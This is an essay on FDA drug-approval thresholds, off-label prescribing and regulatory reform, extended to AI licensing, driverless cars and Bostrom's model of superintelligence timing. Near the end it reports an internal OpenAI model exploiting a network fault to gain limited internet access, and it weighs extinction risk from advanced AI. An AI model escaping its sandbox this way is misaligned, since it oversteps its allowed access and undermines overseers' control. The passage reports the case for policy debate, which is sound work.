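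Lo and colleagues later applied the method to 23 late-stage cancers with more realistic inputs. They gave each drug a 35 percent chance of working, based on past cancer trials, and assumed that a working drug would usually extend a patient's remaining life by 30 percent. The best threshold for pancreatic cancer was still 26.6 percent, partly because they assumed much smaller trials, which miss too many good drugs unless the threshold is loose. The best threshold was above 2.5 percent for all 23 cancers. This makes the case for leniency in fatal cancers fairly solid, but the exact figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Raising the assumed chance that a brain cancer drug was useless from 65 to 80 percent lowered its threshold from 48 to 19 percent. The researchers also left out drug prices, which would justify stricter thresholds.

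Another way to find $L_1$ and $L_2$ is to ask patients. *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) used a survey in which people with heart failure chose between imaginary devices with different risks and benefits. Their answers implied that approving a bad device was about 3.5 times as bad as rejecting a good one. For a trial of 1,200 patients, the best threshold was 3.2 percent, close to the conventional one. Device makers and the FDA paid for the study, and the device makers might have preferred a looser threshold.

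The average combined patients with very different preferences. The more risk-tolerant patients, who were more likely to have a cardiac device already, would have done best with a threshold of 9.4 percent. The most cautious would not have wanted the device even if it worked as hoped. The threshold was also sensitive to the device's risks. Increasing the added rate of complications from 10 to 12.5 percent cut it to 1.3 percent.

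### What the formula leaves out

Tabarrok thinks calculations like these still understate the case for leniency. He argues that strict approval discourages companies from developing drugs, that averages conceal differences between patients, and that bad approvals tend to get corrected more than bad rejections do.

The argument about incentives is right about cost but is a weaker case for looser thresholds. In the worked example, loosening the threshold from 2.5 to 13 percent raises a working drug's chance of passing from 90 to 98 percent, while a useless drug's chance rises fivefold. Companies with weak candidates would therefore gain the most. Companies with good candidates would benefit from cheaper trials, since at 13 percent they could keep a 90 percent chance of success with about 45 percent fewer patients. Companies would then develop some drugs that nobody develops now, but they would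 also gamble on more doubtful ones. Lo and his colleagues shared this worry about their cancer thresholds, and suggested that such approvals should expire unless later data confirmed that the drug worked.

Tabarrok's argument about differences between patients is stronger. Rejecting a heart drug denies it to cautious and risk-tolerant patients alike, while approving it would let each group choose. Differences in how patients respond to a drug are harder to act on. A drug that fails on average may still help a minority, but doctors can't prescribe it sensibly until someone identifies those patients, which usually takes another trial. The drug may also harm a minority without this showing in the average.

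Accounting for how mistakes get corrected would change the answer most. Doctors can see what happens when a bad drug is on sale, and the regulator can withdraw it, but hardly anyone takes a good drug that was rejected, so no new evidence appears and the mistake can last indefinitely. Correcting a bad approval faster makes $L_1$ smaller. Lo and his colleagues assumed that a toxic cancer drug would stay on sale for ten years. If two years were more realistic, the loss would shrink to a fifth, which would move the threshold by the same amount as making a missed drug five times worse.

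How quickly regulators find their mistakes depends largely on the studies that companies promise to do after approval. Hilzenrath (2026) reports in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices* that hundreds of these were behind schedule in September 2026. Hilzenrath describes Tavneos, a drug for a group of rare autoimmune diseases, which the FDA approved in 2021 over the objections of some of its own experts. One objection was that the safety data were limited, so the agency ordered a further study of 300 patients, but the manufacturer had enrolled 21 by the autumn of 2025.

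Meanwhile the FDA identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug had possibly or probably caused, and in April 2026 it proposed to withdraw the approval. The system was therefore correcting itself, but the correction took almost five years and depended on reports of injured patients. Such reports can reveal an unusual injury, but they rarely show that a drug is ineffective.

Accelerated approval for cancer drugs has a better record. Most of the drugs approved this way between 2011 and 2020 later won full approval or left the market, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. Full approval does not always mean that a drug extends life, because the FDA sometimes accepts another surrogate endpoint in the confirmatory trial. Dardouri and DiStefano, in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, counted 24 overdue study requirements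 for accelerated approvals in January 2026, 20 of them for cancer. Half were less than about five months late, but one was nearly five years late. The largest group of affected patients was about 35,000 people with a particular form of advanced lung cancer.

On this evidence, bad approvals get corrected, but slowly, and more reliably when the regulator requires a specific trial for the drug to stay on the market. A regulator could reasonably be more lenient where it can enforce that requirement, but it would be rash to assume that ordinary use will reveal which drugs are useless.

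### Who would run the trials?

The strongest objection to loosening the rules is that the formula assumes the trial would still take place. A company runs a large trial mainly because it cannot sell the drug without one. If it could, it might not run an expensive trial that could show the drug is worthless. Patients would also have less reason to accept a placebo when their doctor could prescribe the drug. The slow enrollment for Tavneos fits this argument, though rare diseases are always difficult to study.

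Without good trials, $d$ would shrink towards zero, and the regulator or the doctor would have to rely on the odds alone. If one candidate in ten works and missing a good drug is five times as bad as approving a useless one, the best policy is to refuse every untested drug, because nine chances of a small loss outweigh one chance of a loss five times as large. Patients would then lose the good drug along with the bad ones. The approval requirement is therefore useful partly because it creates evidence that nobody would otherwise pay for, and a count of deaths from delay omits that benefit.

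Klein and Tabarrok reply that American medicine already works without an efficacy requirement much of the time. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one purpose, doctors may legally prescribe it for any other. Doctors learn about these off-label uses from journals, colleagues and university trials, and off-label treatment is routine in cancer care and children's medicine. Klein and Tabarrok argue that if doctors can judge a drug's later uses without the FDA, they could judge its first use too.

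This is a serious reply, because it points to an existing system that few doctors want to abolish, but the evidence for off-label prescribing is often weak. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford estimated in 2006 that about a fifth of prescriptions for common drugs were off-label, and that nearly three-quarters of those had little or no scientific support. Some of these treatments probably work, but nobody has a strong commercial reason to test them.

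In the 1980s, many doctors prescribed drugs off-label to suppress irregular heartbeats in heart attack survivors, on the sensible theory that such heartbeats can kill. In 1989, a publicly funded trial, CAST, reported that patients on two of these drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients on a placebo. Doctors prescribing the drugs in good faith had not noticed the extra deaths, because heart attack survivors often die anyway. Supporters of off-label prescribing can fairly say that researchers discovered the harm without an FDA requirement.

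Off-label prescribing also depends on the first approval, because the company had to establish a dose and study the common side effects before it could sell the drug. The practice is a good argument for letting doctors use approved drugs freely, but it is much weaker evidence about new drugs that nobody has had to test.

### Possible reforms

One proposal is to keep the FDA's reviews but end its power to block drugs. The agency would certify drugs that met its standard, and companies could sell others if they labeled them as uncertified. Patients willing to take more risk would no longer have to wait for a drug to meet a standard that suits cautious patients. Whether companies still ran trials would depend on how much certification was worth to them, and it would be worth a lot if insurers refused to pay for uncertified drugs.

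Doctors' reluctance to prescribe propranolol off-label suggests that they would care about certification too. If they did, companies would want their drugs certified, which favors the proposal. But many patients would still wait for the FDA to certify a drug, so certification would not eliminate deaths from delay.

Recognizing foreign approvals would be a smaller change. The United States would accept a drug once a trusted regulator elsewhere had approved it, so companies would still need to run trials but would avoid a second review. That would have helped when the FDA was years behind Britain, but it would help less now that most new drugs reach Americans first. Companies would also be tempted to apply to whichever trusted regulator was easiest to satisfy. Misoprostol and thalidomide were both on sale abroad while the FDA was still reviewing them, so a recognition rule could have let in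 both, depending on whose approvals counted.

Setting a different threshold for each disease follows most directly from the formula, and it keeps the requirement to run trials. But it is hard to agree on the losses. Lo and his colleagues proposed a board of patients, doctors, companies and officials to set them. The categories would have to be narrow, because the same method gave a threshold of 23 percent for late-stage prostate cancer and between 1 and 2 percent for trials in early-stage disease. The FDA already relaxes its standard informally. Chaudhuri and colleagues cite its approvals of eteplirsen for muscular dystrophy in 2016 and aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease in 2021, both despite disputed evidence. With an explicit threshold, everyone would at least know in advance how far the agency would relax its standard.

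The FDA took a step in this direction in January 2026 with its draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. Bayesian statistics combines a trial's results with a "prior", which expresses what researchers knew beforehand, as $p_0$ and $p_1$ do in the formula. The guidance keeps 2.5 percent as the usual standard for conventional trials. But where a company has relevant earlier evidence and the agency agrees, the company can instead aim for a high enough probability that the drug works. It can also use the same reasoning as the formula and propose criteria that "minimize the expected loss", taking into account how serious the disease is and whether other treatments exist.

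In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek write that the FDA no longer insists on controlling the Type I error rate when a trial uses an informative prior, which they call "a major break from the past". They welcome the change, but warn that a company could choose an optimistic prior to make its drug look better. The FDA's draft also allows skeptical priors where similar drugs have repeatedly failed. These would require stronger evidence for approval, as the one-in-ten assumption does in the worked example.

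The draft may not change much at first. It is not binding and does not specify losses for any disease. Witold (2026) noted in *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* that the discussion of expected loss is one very general paragraph, and found it hard to imagine anyone confidently building a trial around it. Companies that want predictable decisions will probably stick with 2.5 percent until the FDA has approved a few drugs the new way.

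Dropping the requirement for a second trial is a less theoretical change and could matter more. The FDA traditionally expected two successful trials. At a 2.5 percent threshold, two independent trials would together pass only about one useless drug in 1,600, while a single trial would pass one in 40. In June 2026 the FDA's revised draft *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* set out how a company can rely on one good trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as data on how the drug works in the body. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), this makes the former exception the default. The confirmatory evidence will catch some of the extra useless drugs, but dropping the second trial is still a far bigger step than moving the threshold from 2.5 to 5 percent.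 Much of this change came before the new draft. More than two-thirds of the new drugs approved in 2024 rested on a single study, according to a report carried by KFF Health News (2026).

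## Does the argument apply to AI?

In May 2026 the Trump administration considered making AI companies get approval before releasing new models. According to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, wanted companies to release models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The immediate worry was that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people break into business and government networks.

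Opponents immediately used the drug argument. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay in the newsletter Out of Control, starts with the beta blockers and then discusses the "invisible graveyard" for which nobody blames the FDA. It argues that holding back a general-purpose model could do more harm than holding back a drug, because the model has uses across the whole economy. Ross Marchand, who runs the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, made much the same argument in the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026), though he didn't use the phrase "invisible graveyard". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had gone further in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, calling deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented "a form of murder".

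Some of the evidence in these pieces is weak. The Out of Control essay contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months for which an AI model stays current. But the drug figure covers everything from discovery to registration, and FDA review is a small part of that. The comparison is still partly valid, because a six-month review would take up half the useful life of a model that lasts a year. Marchand points out that the FDA approved 46 new drugs in 2025, fewer than the year before, although the number in testing had grown from about 11,000 to more than 14,000 since the pandemic. Most drugs that entered testing after 2022 would not be ready for approval yet, so these figures are weak evidence of the agency's caution.

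Both writers also overlook that people waiting for a new AI model can use the previous one, while patients waiting for the first drug for a disease have nothing else to take. This limits the harm from delaying a model to the difference in performance between the old and new versions, which may be small for reading scans and large for finding new cures.

The White House quickly backed away from an "FDA for AI." Trump postponed a planned order on the day he was due to sign it (Görgen, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, 2026). The order he signed on June 2 only invited companies to submit their top models for vetting (560 The Answer, *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*, 2026). His adviser David Sacks stressed that it "expressly forbids" a new licensing system (NewsBusters, *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, 2026).

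Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, revived the idea in October, as Shibu (2026) reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI*. He said on a podcast that AI companies, like drug companies, should have to convince a regulator before release. By his estimate, convincing the regulator costs a drug company about a billion dollars, and he thought AI should face at least as high a bar (凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026)). He valued AI's uses in science and medicine too highly to want its development to stop, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). A billion-dollar test would burden small companies most and could cause an AI equivalent of drug loss.

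The United States relies on voluntary measures for now. In September, six companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December, they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with standards for their controls to follow in January (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). But a Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), and a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*).

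Supporters of approval rules can answer the graveyard argument without appealing to the risk of catastrophe. AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?*, a memo from a meeting of experts on drugs and AI, argues that FDA-style rules could make AI companies produce evidence about benefits as well as harms, as drug companies already must. Regulators need evidence of an AI product's benefits to judge whether they outweigh its risks, and the memo considers that evidence lacking.

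This is a good reply to the Out of Control essay, which lists faster diagnosis and drug discovery among the benefits at stake but does not estimate how many lives they would save. Anyone counting deaths from delay needs that number, and an efficacy requirement would help supply it. However, the memo acknowledges that such rules suit particular applications better than the general models they are built on, because nobody can list all the harms a general model might do. The memo's participants also disagreed on some points.

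### Driverless cars

A driverless car is the AI product most like a drug. Its harms are crashes, which happen one at a time, and police and insurers already count them. The authorities can suspend a dangerous system, and crash rates exist for the alternative, human drivers.

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, compared allowing self-driving cars on the road once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Under the first policy, the cars would still kill many people, but fewer than the drivers they replaced, and experience on the road would help companies improve them. Early introduction saved more lives in nearly all of their scenarios, and in some the difference was hundreds of thousands of lives over thirty years. These were projections, since nobody then knew when the cars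 would meet even the lower standard.

The evidence on driverless cars is now much better. Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for the think tank CEPA, cites early figures from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, in which its cars were 6.7 times less likely than human drivers to have a crash that injured someone. In 2025 Waymo's researchers published a larger comparison covering 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Crashes with a suspected serious injury were 85 percent rarer than for human drivers, with a margin of error from 39 to 99 percent. By September 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles, and the company put the reduction at about 90 percent.

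The comparison group is human drivers of ordinary vehicles on city streets in the same areas. It includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. But if the cars replace average drivers, the average is the right comparison for estimating the harm from delay. A bigger gap in the evidence is that the cars haven't driven far enough for a reliable comparison of death rates. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have had only one or two over the same distance.

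Suppose, though, that driverless cars cut deaths per mile by 80 percent, somewhat less than they cut serious injuries. About 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year. If driverless cars eventually did half the driving, they would prevent about 16,000 deaths a year, and a rule that delayed the whole rollout by a year would lead to that many more deaths. If they did 1 percent of the driving, the figure would be 320. A ban in one city might lead to far fewer additional deaths still if the company sent its cars to another city instead.

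Officials who regulate self-driving cars face the same uneven blame as drug reviewers. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a self-driving car operated by Cruise. The car hit her and dragged her about twenty feet. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, partly because it said the company had misrepresented safety information. About 110 people die on American roads on an average day, but no agency responds by suspending human driving. The suspension may still have been right, because a regulator needs reports it can trust to judge whether a company's cars are safe.

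Driverless cars are therefore the strongest case for the graveyard argument outside medicine. Waymo's record supports letting it expand, but it isn't evidence that another company's cars are safe. Williamson suggests restricting where and when a new system may drive until it has been shown to be safe. That would limit the harm from an unsafe system while still producing the evidence needed for approval.

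### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

For advanced general-purpose AI, the possible benefits and harms are both far larger. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure disease and reverse aging. Bostrom weighs the benefits and harms only for people now alive and leaves future generations for later work.

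Bostrom's first model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. If it works, everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy when the chance of failure, $x$, satisfies

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40,$$

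which means any chance below about 97 percent. That figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If success raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

The choice between now and never leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make the system safer. In Bostrom's second model, people die at a rate $m_0$ before the launch and at a much lower rate $m_1$ after a successful one. The chance of catastrophe starts at $c_0$ and shrinks at a rate $r$, so that after $t$ years it is $c_0e^{-rt}$. Expected remaining life is then

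$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\left(1-c_0e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}.$$

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the years that follow. The best delay is

$$t^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{c_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1},$$

or no delay if this is negative. In effect, people should wait as long as another year of safety work reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than their chance of dying that year and missing a successful launch. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays, among others.

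| Yearly fall in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make the most sense when safety work helps but takes time. Waiting is least useful when the work makes almost no difference, and it need not last long when the work is very fast.

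Bostrom's model overstates the deaths caused by a short delay about threefold. It sets the annual death rate, $m_0$, at 2.5 percent, so that people have 40 years left on average. But a short delay loses only the people who die during it, and the world's actual death rate is about 0.75 percent, because most people now alive will not die for decades. If the initial risk is 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, using the actual death rate, which rises slowly as today's population ages, lengthens the best delay from eight months to roughly ten years.

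The gap narrows under Bostrom's other assumptions. If people discount future years at 3 percent and life after the launch is twice as good, the optimal delay in the same case rises from zero to about two and a half years.

His later models also let the speed of safety work vary. Researchers can learn the most once they have the finished system to study, so he assumes that risk falls very fast for a few months, fairly fast for another year, and slowly after that. In two of his eight scenarios, the system already exists. With a 20 percent risk, the best pause in both is 1.3 years. With a 50 percent risk, it is still 1.3 years in one, but 4.1 years in the other, where he assumes faster safety work after the early gains. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". However, nobody has measured how fast work on such a system would reduce the risk.

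In another version, developers test the system as they go, launching early if it keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing. This does better than any fixed delay and resembles an approval rule. Bostrom thinks a rule allowing deployment once a system meets safety standards might be better in theory than a ban, but that regulators would struggle to write precise enough standards.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favoring a rush to superintelligence, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as driving the work into secret military programs or to less careful countries.

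### What would a year's delay have to achieve?

A simpler calculation avoids most of these assumptions. About 0.75 percent of the world's people, or about 62 million, die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a share $f$ of those deaths, then delaying it by a year would mean that $0.75f$ percent of the people now alive die when it could have saved them. If we count only people now alive, the delay is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of everyone dying by more than $0.75f$ percentage points, but counting anything else could change the answer.

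| Assumptions | Reduction in risk needed |
|---|---|
| AI would prevent every death | 0.75 points |
| AI would prevent one death in ten | 0.075 points |
| One in ten; each person saved gains 10 years, and extinction costs each person 40 | 0.019 points |
| One in ten; future people together count for ten times as much as everyone now alive | 0.007 points |

Counting life-years favors waiting if AI brings ordinary medical progress, because most people who die in a given year are old and have few years left to lose. This no longer holds if AI would give everyone 1,400 years, since an old person who just missed it would lose about as much as a young one. Uncertainty about the benefits lowers $f$, because a one-in-five chance of preventing half of all deaths prevents the same number, on average, as preventing one death in ten.

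A delay may not achieve even these small reductions. If the risk is 5 percent and a year of safety work cuts it by a tenth, the gain is half a percentage point, easily enough for every row except the first. If the risk is 1 percent and a year's work cuts it by a hundredth, the gain is 0.01 percentage points, which is enough only if future people count heavily. A delay could also raise the risk if it let a more reckless developer take the lead. The case for a year's delay therefore depends mainly on how much it would reduce the risk, which counting the people who die during that year does not measure.

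Even a large weight on future generations does not justify waiting forever, because other catastrophes could end humanity in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) puts the best time to launch at the point when the percentage by which AI risk falls each year has dropped to the yearly risk from everything else. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Some readers of Bostrom's paper objected to weighing future people in this way, because a large enough number of them would make the eight billion people now alive almost irrelevant.

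### Where AI differs from a drug

Regulators can withdraw a bad drug, but nobody could reverse human extinction caused by AI. The calculations above already treat extinction as a total loss, so they need no further adjustment for its permanence. But extinction would also remove the chance to learn from the mistake. Regulators can estimate how often drugs fail from data on thousands of earlier ones. No such data exists for superintelligence, and Bostrom's testing model starts by treating risks from 1 to 99 percent as equally likely. Most AI harms are less extreme, and a company can correct a faulty model that it runs on its own computers, though it can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

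A rule modeled on the FDA might also apply too late, because an AI model can reach outside systems before anyone sells it. A drug still in a company's laboratory can do little harm to the public. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, describes an internal OpenAI model that exploited a network fault in September to gain limited internet access. Lorica is generally wary of new regulation but supports security rules and outside testing that cover internal models.

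Critics of the graveyard argument also point out that AI-designed drugs will still need clinical trials. Williamson mentions that Google DeepMind hopes to cut drug discovery from five years to two. Based on the figures from the late 1990s, human testing and review would add 7.3 years, so a drug would arrive after about nine years instead of twelve. AI could save at most those three years for a drug that people would have found anyway.

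If only AI could find a cure, delaying the AI by a year would delay the cure by a year, even though the cure would still have to go through trials. Similarly, approving a drug late does harm even if its uptake is slow. The exception is when trials are the bottleneck. If promising drugs are already waiting for trial patients and funding, finding more of them sooner saves few lives.

Readers of Bostrom's paper also argued over whether delaying a cure harms anyone. One pointed out that a cancer patient can sue the factory whose chemicals caused the disease, but not the scientist who retired a year before finding the cure. On that view, the disease kills the patient, and the delay is a failure to help. Another replied by comparing a government that blocks AI to someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head.

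The surgeon comparison works well against the FDA, which can stop a willing company from selling to a willing patient. It works less well for superintelligence, because the risk would fall on billions of people who never agreed to it. Their interests also differ. Bostrom notes that the old and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch, while the young lose less by waiting, yet the same launch date applies to everyone. If causing a death is $k$ times as bad as failing to prevent one, the reduction in risk that justifies a delay falls to $0.75f/k$ points. The deaths from delay still count, but in calling them "murder", Andreessen assumes that $k$ is 1 and that the risk to everyone else is negligible.

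Lax rules can have invisible victims too. Someone who gets a wrong diagnosis from a hospital's software may never learn that the hospital used AI. Even when the victim knows, it is hard to prove what caused the harm, according to the AI Now Institute memo. If a chatbot made slightly more people delay seeing a doctor, nobody could tell which deaths resulted.

The politics also differ because AI companies, unlike most patients waiting for a drug, know what they want to release and have the means to say so. The technology industry and other parts of the White House resisted Hassett's licensing idea, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, and an order ruled licensing out less than four weeks after his remark. Companies do not speak for everyone who might benefit, especially people too poor to be customers, but it is hard to argue that officials hear only about the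 dangers.

Fear of blame is also a weaker safeguard against the largest risks. An official who allows an AI system that causes a serious accident may face a congressional hearing, but after human extinction no one would be left to blame the official. An official who cared only about blame could therefore be too strict about chatbots and driverless cars and too lenient about superintelligence.
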